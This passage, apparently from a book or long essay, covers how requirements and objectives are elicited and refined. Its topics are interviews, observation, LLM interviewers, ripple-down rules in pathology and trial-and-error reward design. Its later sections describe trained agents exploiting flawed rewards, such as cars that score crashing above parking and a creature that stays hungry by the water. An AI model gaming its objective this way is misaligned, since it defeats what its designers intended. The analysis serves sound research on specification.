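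These percentages do not measure how much tacit knowledge an interview recovers. The researchers devised the categories while analysing their own interviews, and they offer the figures as illustration, not as validation. The sample also leaves out any misunderstanding that never came to light. One customer who wanted an automatic baby swing asked for "something that can change". The analyst assumed she meant the frequency of the movement and asked nothing further. Much later she described choosing sequences of movement in different directions, and he realised he had been designing the wrong swing. Errors like this, which only a later remark revealed, made up 7 per cent of the recorded ambiguities with domain experts and 1 per cent with engineers.

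The customer also has to mention something related to the hidden requirement, or the analyst has to come across it by chance. The art historian knew that many of the photographs he needed existed only on paper, but had not thought this relevant. He mentioned it only because the analyst wrongly assumed that they were digital and asked for the file format. An engineer who describes the arm's behaviour to a nurse in detail, including wrong guesses, gives her more to correct than one who asks what else she needs.

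### Watching people work

Observation can reveal knowledge that people do not know they have, because they do not have to put it into words. In *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues report what observation added at DNV, a company that inspects ships and issues the certificates they need to sail in international waters. DNV was replacing the software that about 1,000 surveyors use to plan inspections and record faults. Its developers had already asked surveyors for input in a three-day workshop with 50 of them, and they tested new features with the same group every two or three months in video calls where the surveyors shared their screens.

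The researchers interviewed nine people: four developers, two managers and three surveyors. They also spent over 80 hours shadowing seven surveyors through storage tanks and up crane towers. Minutes after boarding, one surveyor decided to check all the lights certified for use around explosive gases. When asked why, he cited experience and clues he had gathered on boarding, and called it a "gut feeling". Such clues include fresh paint, an untidy deck and signs of stress in the crew. He found this knowledge impossible to describe to developers, and other surveyors said the same of theirs.

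The knowledge the surveyor could not put into words was mostly a *method*, a sense of where to look, so this example supports the objection to formal objectives less than it seems to. Inspection can settle whether a light is fit for an explosive atmosphere. A designer could reward a ship-surveying machine for the faults it found and let it discover its own clues, as with the cycling robot.

The missing *standards* were much easier to put into words. DNV's old checklists showed newly added items in red, but a later system dropped the colour, so surveyors had to hunt through menus for what was new. On deck, surveyors recorded faults during short, unpredictable breaks, such as while the crew measured the gas in a tank. The application needed too many taps for that, so they took photographs or handwritten notes instead. A specification could require in one line that new items appear in red, or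 that a surveyor can record a fault within a few taps.

Some of what the researchers saw had no obvious place in a specification. A survey goes more smoothly when the surveyor gets on with the captain and crew, who open hatches and stop maintenance work for him. Surveyors build this relationship over coffee on the bridge, where everyone gathers round a drawing or checklist to plan the day. The developers did not know that their software had a part in this, and the surveyors had not told them because they considered it informal and irrelevant. DNV had added a chat function, hoping to store surveyors' discussions of difficult problems, but the surveyors used it for simple matters and telephoned each other about the hard ones.

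Sporsem and colleagues classify recording faults during breaks as an unknown unknown, because surveyors were not readily aware of it when they described their work. Under Ferrari and colleagues' definition, it would be an unknown known, because the surveyors did know it in practice. In interviews the surveyors simplified and generalised, but on deck they could explain a detail by pointing to what was happening. This suggests that much of what people "cannot say" depends on where they are when someone asks.

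Observation is expensive, it depends on something revealing happening while the observer is there, and people may work differently when watched. Sporsem and colleagues argue that a few days of it are still worthwhile. They did not compare observation with another round of interviews, or follow the new software to see whether it improved. They presented their findings to surveyors and management, who largely agreed.

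### Prototypes and requirements without a source

A prototype is an early version that customers can try, so it is the closest of these techniques to a refinement loop. Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, compare the techniques and judge that prototypes have only "limited potential" for bringing out unknown knowns, whereas open-ended questions can help and observation can uncover some by luck. They value prototypes more for grounding a conversation, because a customer and an analyst who look at the same screen are less likely to use one word for two things. The analyst of the baby swing would have learned a lot from a model that rocked in one direction.

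That rating would seriously weaken the reply to the objection if it applied to refinement loops in general. But it is the judgement of two experienced researchers, not a measurement, and a mock-up of a screen differs from a trained agent. A mock-up shows only what its makers thought to put in it, whereas training drives an agent into behaviour that nobody had imagined. DNV's experience does illustrate a limit that mock-ups share with trials on a dummy. A surveyor sharing his screen from a desk is not waiting for a tank or wearing gloves, so the test does not expose the trouble with the menus.

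Analysts use prototypes, interviews and observation to find requirements that are missing from the document. Peter Sawyer and Andrew Stone built a tool called Prospect for requirements that are in the document but have no known origin. They explain in *Identifying Tacit Knowledge-Based Requirements* (2006) that such requirements often turn up and that stakeholders will insist they are necessary. Prospect tries to trace each requirement back to the records of the elicitation process, such as interview transcripts and observers' reports. It uses latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that places texts close together when their words tend to occur in similar contexts, so it can match a requirement to a passage that makes the same point in different words. If nothing in the records matches a requirement well, the analyst knows to investigate it.

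A weak match does not prove that the requirement rests on tacit knowledge. Stone and Sawyer (2006) acknowledge in *Using Pre-Requirements Tracing to Investigate Requirements Based on Tacit Knowledge* that a weak match can have many causes, and a lost transcript would presumably produce one too. The tool also cannot find a requirement that never reached the document. It is useful for exposing the unstated reason for a stated rule, which matters when somebody wants to change the rule. Refinement loops will produce many such rules. After thirty corrections, the arm's reward function may contain a penalty for scratching within two seconds of a cough, and an engineer who joins the project later may delete it because nobody recorded the failure that prompted it.

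### Requirements that a draft creates

All these techniques assume that the requirement already exists in a customer's head or habits, but sometimes it may not. *tl;dr* (2024), a paper on what AI will mean for software engineering, calls it well known that people struggle to say what they want from a product before they use it. This may be because using the product reminds them of a preference they already had, or because they had no preference until the product gave them something to react to.

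It can be hard to tell whether an interview has uncovered a goal the person already had or prompted a new one. A physician in the interview study by Ferrari and colleagues wanted software that would help general practitioners diagnose skin conditions. He and the analyst had agreed that the goal was to reduce unnecessary visits to dermatologists. Then he mentioned patients who had been given an antihistamine when they needed an antibiotic. These were mistakes in diagnosis rather than unnecessary visits, and the analyst pointed out the inconsistency. After hesitating for ten seconds, the physician said that the main objective was to help the doctor recognise whether a condition might be severe. Ferrari and colleagues count this as a goal that neither man knew of beforehand. The physician may have had it for years without putting it in those terms, or he may have formed it while he hesitated.

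William Swartout and Robert Balzer made a general argument of this kind in 1982. They held that specifying a system and building it inevitably intertwine, and they opposed the view that developers should finish the specification before they start to build. The limits of the available technology can force changes to the specification, and implementation choices can suggest additions to it. If the arm's engineers choose a fingertip that happens to contain a small heater, the nurse may ask for it to be warm, although she would never have thought to require that beforehand.

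Standards of judgement can change in the same way. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), developers grading the output of language models rapidly revised their criteria, and thinking about particular outputs helped them do so. The paper calls this *criteria drift* and compares it to teachers adjusting a marking scheme once they see which errors their students commonly make. Because the criteria depended partly on which outputs the developers saw, replacing the model could also change the criteria. The paper proposes having people reassess outputs after the criteria change. The developers also graded inconsistently, so some apparent changes in their standards may be noise in how they applied the existing ones.

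Criteria drift strengthens the case for drafting and trying in one way. If the nurse has no view on a warm fingertip until she meets one, then no interviewer, however skilled, could have elicited one beforehand, and only a trial can reveal the requirement. Criteria drift also limits the objection, because an objective that omitted warmth left out something the nurse would come to want, though neither she nor anyone else wanted it at the time.

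However, criteria drift violates the stability condition, and here the loop itself causes the violation. The result may therefore depend on the order of the drafts. A nurse whose first arm never asks permission may come to insist that it ask, while a nurse whose first arm asks before every stroke may come to insist that it stay silent. Both nurses could end up satisfied with different specifications, and it would be odd to say that either loop had uncovered a requirement that was there from the start.

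### Language models as interviewers

In 2013, Sutcliffe and Sawyer wondered whether an automatic requirements analyst was the field's "Holy Grail". They did not expect one for some time because it would need too much knowledge of each domain. Language models have since acquired a great deal of such knowledge from text. Part of their appeal is that they could conduct more interviews. *LLMREI* (2025) points out that interviewing takes great skill, and that a project that can hold only a few interviews may leave out people whose views are critical.

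*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) argues that AI models will probably do badly on tacit knowledge and may invent answers. Needs that nobody has spoken or written down are unlikely to appear in web text, audio or video, and models answer questions less accurately when their training data contain fewer relevant documents.

That reasoning holds for knowledge that nobody has ever recorded, but much of what goes unstated in a project has been recorded elsewhere. The nurse never told the engineers that an elderly patient's skin tears easily, although this fact is in many nursing textbooks. A model trained on those books could ask about it in the first interview. An interviewer also only needs to know what to ask, not how the customer will answer.

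Some researchers use models to infer requirements from what a customer has already said. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) presents a system in which a model first extracts the stated requirements from an interview transcript and links each to its source. Prospect tries to reconstruct such links afterwards. The model then infers plausible requirements that the customer did not state and gives a rationale for each. In the evaluation, which uses twelve transcripts, domain experts judge whether the inferred requirements are actionable, clear and practical. But an expert can find a requirement practical even if the customer never had it, so somebody still has to check it with the customer.

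Other researchers have the model conduct the interview. In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 101 imaginary website projects. They started with complete descriptions of the websites and removed details to produce the vague request a customer might open with. The 632 removed details, about six per project, became the hidden requirements. A language model played the customer and disclosed a hidden requirement only when asked a question relevant to it. The interviewer could ask one question per turn, for at most 20 turns. To check the simulation, the researchers replayed 33 interviews with real people and compared what the simulated and real customers disclosed. Agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

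The table gives the average share of hidden requirements that each model found and the average length of its interviews. Each model ran twice, once asking questions directly and once reasoning in writing before each question.

| Model | Found, asking directly | Found, reasoning first | Turns, asking directly | Turns, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 19% | 11.4 | 5.7 |
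| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 20% | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15% | 20% | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 11% | 20.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 14% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 10% | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 7% | 6.4 | 5.9 |

Even the best result, from DeepSeek V3.2, was about two hidden requirements found out of six. Written reasoning made all seven models more efficient but not reliably more thorough. To measure efficiency, Jin and colleagues give a question at turn i that uncovers a hidden requirement a credit of 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 at the first turn, a half at the third and a third at the seventh. They then divide the total by the best possible score for an interview of that length. A model that asks two good questions and stops therefore gets the maximum efficiency score, even if four of the six requirements remain hidden. DeepSeek's efficiency rose from 0.35 to 0.41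 when it reasoned first, but it also stopped after half as many turns and found far fewer hidden requirements.

Models did worst on visual style, such as layout and aesthetic preferences, where none found more than about 1 per cent of the hidden requirements. Jin and colleagues take this as a weakness in uncovering subjective preferences. The simulated customer had its style requirements in writing and would have disclosed them in reply to a relevant question, but the models seem mostly not to have asked. The experiment therefore does not show that taste is tacit and out of reach. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) likewise reports that free-form chat often produces generic early questions and struggles to uncover implicit requirements. It tries to address this by guiding the model's questions with structured interview experience. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that the model work through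 an explicit map of the kinds of requirement a project can have.

The low scores therefore concern the easiest kind of tacit knowledge, held by a cooperative customer who can express all of it. They also don't establish an upper limit, since the models date from 2025 and early 2026 and the study did not give human analysts the same interviews for comparison. Even a high score would not show that a model can handle criteria drift, because the simulated customer's requirements are fixed before the interview begins. A question about colour might lead a real customer to form a new preference, but the simulated customer is instructed to reply politely that it does not care if colour is not on its list.

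## Expert systems corrected one case at a time

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's judgement, usually by applying rules of the form "if these findings are present, draw this conclusion". Its builders face much the same difficulty as the engineers of the scratching arm, because the specialist can decide cases but cannot fully explain how. Around 1990, pathologists at a Sydney hospital began correcting the rules of such a system one case at a time while it was in daily use. Commercial laboratories later adopted the method, which is among the longest-running examples of iterative refinement based on the judgement of working experts.

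### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Usually, a *knowledge engineer* questioned an expert and wrote the rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in a 1984 book on the medical program MYCIN, describes a dialogue in which the two name the relevant concepts and explain how they relate. Engineers also held structured interviews and had experts sort cards. These methods were slow and left gaps, a problem that became known as the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, attributes it to experts who are unavailable, unwilling, or unable to articulate everything relevant about what they know or how they reason.

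Only the inability involves tacit knowledge. A consultant who keeps cancelling interviews also causes a bottleneck, so a failed expert system is not automatically evidence for Polanyi's view. Not everyone found elicitation hard, either. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff suggests that it may be relatively simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise.

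GARVAN-ES1, built at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, did get past the bottleneck. It added comments to patients' laboratory reports, mostly on thyroid tests, to help general practitioners interpret the results. Richards notes that it was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, and that staff maintained it from 1984 until at least 1989. In *Knowledge maintenance*, Menzies (1999) cites a report by the computer scientist Paul Compton and his co-workers that there was always "one further important addition" to make.

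Adding a rule could also cause new errors, because a rule written for one patient could apply to others whom the system had been handling correctly. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* reports that in rule-based systems of this period, a new rule was easy to add but invariably affected what the system already did.

### Justifying a conclusion instead of reporting it

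Compton and Jansen (1990), in *A philosophical basis for knowledge acquisition*, explained this trouble by arguing that experts never report how they reach a decision. When asked, experts give a justification that fits the occasion. Compton and Jansen hold that these justifications are accurate and adequate in context, and that the difficulties arise when someone takes them out of it.

Suppose a pathologist says that a patient has an underactive thyroid, and a colleague asks why. "Because her TSH is high," the pathologist replies. (TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and it usually rises when the thyroid produces too little hormone.) That answer is enough to distinguish this patient from a healthy one, which is what the colleague wanted. An engineer who writes down "high TSH means an underactive thyroid" turns the answer into a rule about everybody, including patients already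 on treatment. When the pathologist later objects to the rule, she seems to be changing her mind, although she was only talking about one patient.

This would explain why experts' rules were incomplete and kept changing, without assuming that they knew a full set of rules and failed to recite it. To that extent, Compton and Jansen agree with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that experts work by following rules. But they drew a practical conclusion, which was to collect each justification with the case that prompted it and use it only in that context.

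The word "never" is too strong for their evidence, which came from the difficulties of maintaining one system. Even if they are right, their claim is about the expert's method. A laboratory does not need to know how the pathologist thinks if it can collect enough of her verdicts, each with a reason that holds for that case.

### How ripple-down rules work

Correcting a system in the context of a failure was not a new idea. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) credits an earlier program, TEIRESIAS, which helped experts edit MYCIN's rules. *Ripple-down rules*, the technique that grew out of GARVAN-ES1, added a strict limit on where a correction can take effect. It works as follows:

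1. The system reaches a conclusion about a case, and the expert judges it wrong.
2. The system retrieves the *cornerstone case*, the stored case that led someone to write the faulty rule.
3. The expert gives the right conclusion and picks at least one feature that the new case has and the cornerstone case lacks.
4. The system attaches a new rule as an exception to the faulty one and stores the new case with it. It leaves the old rule as it was.

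In the following invented and simplified example, a laboratory starts with one default rule, "no comment", and considers three patients in turn. The thyroid makes the hormone thyroxine, and patients whose thyroid makes too little take thyroxine tablets.

| Patient | TSH | Thyroxine in blood | Takes tablets | Age | Right comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Low | No | 45 | Underactive thyroid |
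| B | High | Low | Yes | 70 | Dose may be too low |
| C | High | High | Yes | 70 | May have missed tablets, then caught up before the test |

For patient A the system makes no comment. The pathologist corrects it and gives high TSH as her reason, which becomes rule 1. Patient B also has high TSH, so rule 1 labels him "underactive thyroid". The pathologist compares him with A, finds that they differ in age and in taking tablets, and chooses the tablets. Patient C then satisfies both rules and gets the comment about a low dose. C differs from B only in the level of thyroxine in the blood, so that becomes the condition of rule 3. The system now contains:

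- Rule 0: no comment.
  - Rule 1: if TSH is high, "underactive thyroid".
    - Rule 2: except that, if the patient takes tablets, "dose may be too low".
      - Rule 3: except that, if thyroxine in the blood is high, "may have missed tablets".

The last rule that a case satisfies supplies the comment. If a case fails a rule's condition, the system skips the exceptions beneath that rule and tries any alternative at the same level. A still gets the right comment because she fails rule 2 and never reaches rule 3. B stops at rule 2. If the pathologist had put "high thyroxine means missed tablets" into an ordinary list of rules, that rule would also have applied to people with an overactive thyroid who take no tablets.

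The protection covers only the cases that the system has stored, and it stores only those that prompted a correction. Suppose that, before B arrived, rule 1 had correctly labelled a patient who took her first tablet on the morning of the test. Nobody corrected that report, so the system did not store it, and rule 2 would now mislabel the same patient. Compton, Preston and colleagues therefore say in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that the check does not amount to total validation.

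A bad reason can also pass the check. "Over 65" separates B from A just as well as "takes tablets" does, and only a later patient would reveal the mistake. In a later, stricter version of the method, which can attach several comments to one case, the expert has to keep adding conditions until the new rule excludes every stored case it should not cover. Compton and colleagues report that experts usually manage this after looking at two or three stored cases.

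The exchange closely resembles discriminative feature feedback, for which learning theorists later proved limits on the number of mistakes. The pathologists had no such guarantee and had to use the system to find out how many corrections they would need to make.

### PEIRS and its successors

The first system to use the method routinely was PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. In nine months of operation it acquired over 950 rules on thyroid function, blood gases and other groups of tests. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his ordinary work, without needing programming skills. Menzies reports that the system came to cover 20 per cent of human biochemistry and that its diagnoses there were 99 per cent accurate. He adds that maintaining a system of 2,000 such rules took a few minutes a day.

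These figures are impressive for a system built entirely from corrections. But the 99 per cent accuracy applies only to the fifth of biochemistry for which pathologists had written rules, and even at that accuracy a laboratory that issued 500 reports a day would put wrong comments on five of them.

The commercial successor, LabWizard, came from the Australian company Pacific Knowledge Systems. Richards reports that 14 laboratories had built about 100 sets of rules with it and had processed some 30 million patient reports. Adding a rule took an expert about one minute on average, even as a system grew to thousands of rules. In older systems, each addition took longer than the last because someone had to check it against everything already there. Compton's *Ripple Down Rules* describes one laboratory whose pathologists had written over 16,000 rules. At a minute each, those rules would have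 taken about 270 hours, or roughly seven working weeks.

Most of these numbers come from people who developed, studied or sold the method. Outsiders were less impressed with expert systems in general. Bruce Friedman, a pathologist at the University of Michigan, told the professional magazine CAP Today that the technology had not fulfilled its potential. His laboratory had succeeded only with rules for its internal use.

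### Did the corrections run out?

If repeated correction captures a fixed standard, the need for new rules should taper off. The published record is unclear on whether it does. Richards reports that laboratories kept adding rules even after they began paying by use, which she takes as a sign that doctors valued the comments. That may be so, but it also means the systems were still changing. Laboratories could have been extending them to new tests, medical practice could have changed, or old rules could still have been turning out to be wrong. To separate these causes, someone would have to count corrections per thousand reports within a fixed group of tests.

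The share of reports that experts let go out unchecked provides indirect evidence. Beamtree (2023), which sells a later product called RippleDown, reports that 12 laboratories used 185 sets of rules to process over 7.5 million reports from April to September 2011. The systems released 85.4 per cent of these automatically and held back the rest, about 1.1 million. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2020) explains that the software shows an expert every report that is the first of its kind, and the expert may then automate the release of others. The release rate measures how far experts trusted the rules, and they might have trusted them too much. Still, pathologists who had to keep correcting their system would be unlikely to let it release most reports on its own.

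Menzies describes an experiment on GARVAN-ES1's cases that compared ripple-down rules with ID3, a program that builds a decision tree from labelled examples without being given reasons. With only hundreds of examples, the expert's rules made far fewer errors than ID3, which caught up at around 5,000. This suggests that the experts' reasons greatly reduced the number of examples needed but were not indispensable. That is encouraging for loops that have to rely on verdicts alone, but less so for the scratching arm, because few patients would tolerate 5,000 scratches.

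### Errors that nobody corrects

The loop works only if someone notices the error, and an expert who no longer reads most reports will miss some. Compton and colleagues describe a possibly apocryphal system that diagnosed pregnancy in a man because nobody had specified that only women become pregnant. To catch such errors, they had an expert system record the values in past cases and warn the expert whenever a new case fell outside them. When they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand, the warnings caught every error, but about 40 per cent of cases produced needless warnings.

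In larger trials, with a program standing in for the expert, the warnings caught many errors but not all. One reason is that the system checked each value separately. If a rule had already handled both children and pensioners, and both low and high results, a high result in a pensioner triggered no warning, even if every earlier high result had come from a child.

Adding exceptions cannot fix some other faults. Ripple-down rules can use a condition such as "TSH is high", but Menzies points out that separate software decides what counts as high, and the expert cannot correct that software by adding rules. She also cannot write a rule about something that is not in the data, such as how the patient looked that morning. The method has no procedure for resolving disagreements between experts, so two experts could keep adding exceptions to each other's rules. A change in the pattern of results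 would be a further difficulty, which the trials by Compton and colleagues avoided by using 21,822 thyroid cases from a period when the pattern appeared stable.

Menzies also doubts that exceptions produce general understanding. He imagines a student taxi driver who learns the way from Sydney to Canberra by being corrected. She may pick up many tricks about particular streets but never learn to find the shortest route on a map, so she would be lost in Melbourne. A laboratory can tolerate this limitation because tomorrow's blood tests will mostly resemble today's.

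Richards describes a project that extended ripple-down rules to a physical skill, flying a simulated aircraft, where much of the pilot's knowledge is subconscious and interviews cannot bring it out. The system had separate sets of rules for the elevator, flaps, roll and throttle. The pilot corrected these rules by discussing particular cases, and a learning program derived more rules from a log of the pilot's actions, so the project did not rely only on reasons the pilot stated.

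A set of rules that is right 99 per cent of the time could also do much worse as an objective for an artificial agent. Training would push the arm towards a bad scratch if the rules happened to score it highest, whereas nothing changes blood samples to get a favourable comment.

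## Editing a reward or logical specification after a failure

When a pathologist adds an exception to a set of ripple-down rules, the comments on most other patients stay the same. An edit to a reward function can change behavior well beyond the case it was meant to fix, because training maximizes the total reward, including the new term. For example, the scratching arm loses 1,000 points for each step at which it presses too hard, while a full minute of sawing earns 3,600 points before penalties. If the motors are so jerky that the arm incurs the penalty at least four times in every minute of sawing, it scores best by never touching the patient. The engineers, who meant to make the scratching gentler, will discover only after retraining that they have stopped it altogether.

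### Write, train, watch, edit

Even so, most people who design rewards write one, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and then edit the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

Research on self-driving cars had already shown the same habit. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers and examined ten of them closely, largely through correspondence with their authors. All eight teams that described their process had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its problem by giving the reward function, the conditions that end a run, the length of a time step and the *discount factor* (how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one).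 Readers of the other nine could not have worked out exactly what the designers had trained the car to do, let alone corrected it.

Knox and colleagues then tested the rewards without training anything, by comparing the total score for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the score for a car that stays parked. They could do this calculation for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

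The other two rewards passed that test, so Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash under each reward and still score as well as a parked car. Suppose a successful trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. A car that crashes on one trip in six then breaks even, since its five successful trips earn the 50 points that the crash loses. If trips are 10 kilometres long and the crash comes halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still match a parked car's score. One of the nine papers concerned a racing game, and the crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but errors in that estimate could hardly account for a gap that large.

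Repeated trials had not exposed the weak collision penalties. The designers were watching trained cars, and a car that has learned to avoid most collisions looks fine even if its reward barely penalises them. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in these papers and suspect that trial and error had removed them. If so, refinement fixed the failures that appeared in trials. Some designers may also have had a reason to keep the penalty low, because a heavy one can teach a car that still drives badly to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty at the outset and raising the penalty used in training towards it as the driving improves.

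Knox and colleagues also object to trial and error on principle, because nobody should adjust a problem to suit one candidate solution, but they accept it in two cases. Designers may tune *reward shaping*, which is extra reward that guides learning, if they keep it separate from the reward that defines the task. They may also edit the task reward when watching an agent changes their understanding of what a good outcome is. This second exception covers the refinement loop, including criteria drift. Problems arise when an edit looks similar but has another purpose. If the arm is slow to find the itch and an engineer adds points for hovering near the forearm, she has changed the objective without learning anything about the patient. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers. In one, a car was rewarded for staying in the centre of the track and reportedly failed to take the best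 line as a result.

### Thirty experts and a goal they all knew

Booth and colleagues studied trial and error on a task whose goal can be stated in one sentence. In *Hungry Thirsty*, a simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps it can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A designer can state the goal exactly by awarding 1 point whenever the creature is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

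The researchers first checked whether a reward that works well with one training method also does so with another. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12. For a smaller set of 107 rewards and four different algorithms, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, agents accumulated about 232,000 hunger-free steps under one algorithm and 107 steps under another. Repeated runs narrowed that gap but did not close it.

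If results depend this heavily on the algorithm and its settings, engineers in a refinement loop may rewrite a sound reward because the training was poor. The simple account of repair excludes this possibility by assuming that training produces whatever behaviour the draft rewards, so that a bad run reveals a fault in the draft.

Next, 30 people from four American research universities each had an hour to train the best creature they could. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. Each person tried about four rewards on average.

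Booth and colleagues call a reward an *invalid task specification* if the best behaviour under that reward is not the best behaviour for the task. They tested this by calculating a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward directly, so a participant's weak training could not affect the result. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid. With them in opposite corners, only 14 were valid, and the other 16 (53 per cent) failed to specify the task even though their designers had a written description of it in front of them.

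One participant gave −0.05 points for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. A creature that stays by the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty earns half a point at most steps. To earn the full point, it must reach the food before it gets thirsty. If the food is three steps away, its chance is 0.9³, or 73 per cent, and the trip is worthwhile. If the food is nine steps away, the chance falls to 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent, and the creature does better by staying at the water and remaining permanently hungry.

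A designer could easily miss this flaw. The program drew new positions for the food and water each time someone trained an agent. If all pairs of corners are equally likely, a third of the layouts put food and water in opposite corners. A designer who trains three agents then has a (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent, chance of never seeing such a layout. Even a designer who sees one may be watching an agent that has not yet learned to exploit the flaw.

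The usual mistake was to grade each condition by how good it seemed. Most participants (83 per cent) said, roughly, that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and so should get the most points, and that being both was worst. Only 30 per cent mentioned how points add up over time, although training maximises the total.

Booth and colleagues also report that many participants *overfitted*, meaning that they tuned the reward to one way of training. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This result is weaker than the one about validity. "Better" meant a lead of 20,000 hunger-free steps over 5,000 runs, an average of four steps per 200-step run. Participants also had a reason to fit the reward to the algorithm they chose, because the best agents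 trained with those algorithms earned a cash bonus.

Tacit knowledge played no part in these failures, since everyone knew the goal and the four numbers could express it. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain version, yet 97 per cent of participants added shaping anyway. A reward that goes wrong is poor evidence that its designers wanted something they could not put into words. But the study also weakens the reply to the objection. If trained people misspecify a goal they can state, even after several rounds of trying and editing, they can hardly expect the same procedure to recover a goal they cannot state. The experiment covered only one toy task and lasted an hour, and participants had no tools for finding the hard layouts. Booth and colleagues suggest that designers write the reward twice, once to define the task and once to help the algorithm learn.

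### The written reward as evidence

Several rewards can produce the same behaviour in every trial but different behaviour elsewhere. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that counts progress but leaves out passenger comfort. The car may learn to accelerate and brake hard, and a simulation without passengers will produce no complaints. Likewise, the arm's dummy has no bruises, so a reward that ignores bruises trains the arm to behave the same way in these trials as one that forbids touching them. The engineers could not tell which one they had written, however many trials they ran on the dummy.

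Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should not take its written reward literally outside the setting its designer had in mind. Instead, it should treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. In their model, a trajectory τ has a list of features φ(τ), such as the number of steps on dirt and on grass, and its score is a weighted sum of them. The designer wants the weights w but writes down the proxy weights v, with a training setting M in mind. The probability that she writes v is:

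P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w·φ(τ)])

The average E covers the trajectories that a robot pursuing v would follow in M. A proxy is therefore more probable the better its behaviour *in training* scores under the *true* weights. The number β represents the designer's skill. With β equal to 1, a proxy whose behaviour truly scores 8 is e², or about seven times, as probable as one whose behaviour scores 6. With β equal to 0, the designer picks proxies at random. Bayes's rule then turns this around. It starts from a prior P(w), the probabilities assigned to the possible true weights before seeing the proxy, and gives their probabilities afterwards:

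P(w | v, M) ∝ P(v | w, M) · P(w)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a designer called Alice, whose robot has to reach a pot of gold and should prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map has no lava, and she doesn't think of it. The weight she would really give to lava doesn't affect the score of anything the robot does on that map, because the robot never steps on lava there. Her proxy therefore carries information about dirt and grass but none about lava, and the probabilities for the lava weight remain the same as in the prior.

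The robot then needs a way to act under that uncertainty, and averaging is not enough. In an invented example, each step on dirt loses 1 point, and the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. A short route takes four steps on dirt and two on lava, and a detour takes ten steps on dirt.

| Lava weight | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| +10 | +16 | −10 |
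| Average | −4 | −10 |
| Worst case | −24 | −10 |

A robot that maximises its average reward across the possible weights drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample possible weights and choose the route with the best worst-case reward, which here is the detour.

In simulation, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. A harder version removed the lava feature. Each type of terrain produced 50 sensor readings, and the designer built her reward from examples of dirt, grass and target only. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the reward used the raw readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three familiar types. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference became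 harder because it reasoned from behaviour planned on the sorted terrain rather than the raw readings. Still, a robot can be careful about something its designer had no term for if its sensors register the difference. The arm might avoid a bruise that appears in its camera image, but it could not if its only inputs were the ten checks on the engineers' list.

"Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges that the same caution also keeps the robot away from good things that are new. Nearly everything at a bedside is new to the robot, and an arm that avoided whatever the dummy lacked might never touch a living forearm. According to the paper, the main benefit is likely to come from asking the designer follow-up questions. This would make the method a means of exposure within the refinement loop, because the engineers would hear about bruises before the arm had touched one. The method does little for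 recognition, however, because its likelihood assumes that the designer had good reason to approve of the training behaviour. If the nurse has missed the reddened skin, the method treats the engineers' satisfaction with a hard-pressing arm as evidence that they want hard pressing.

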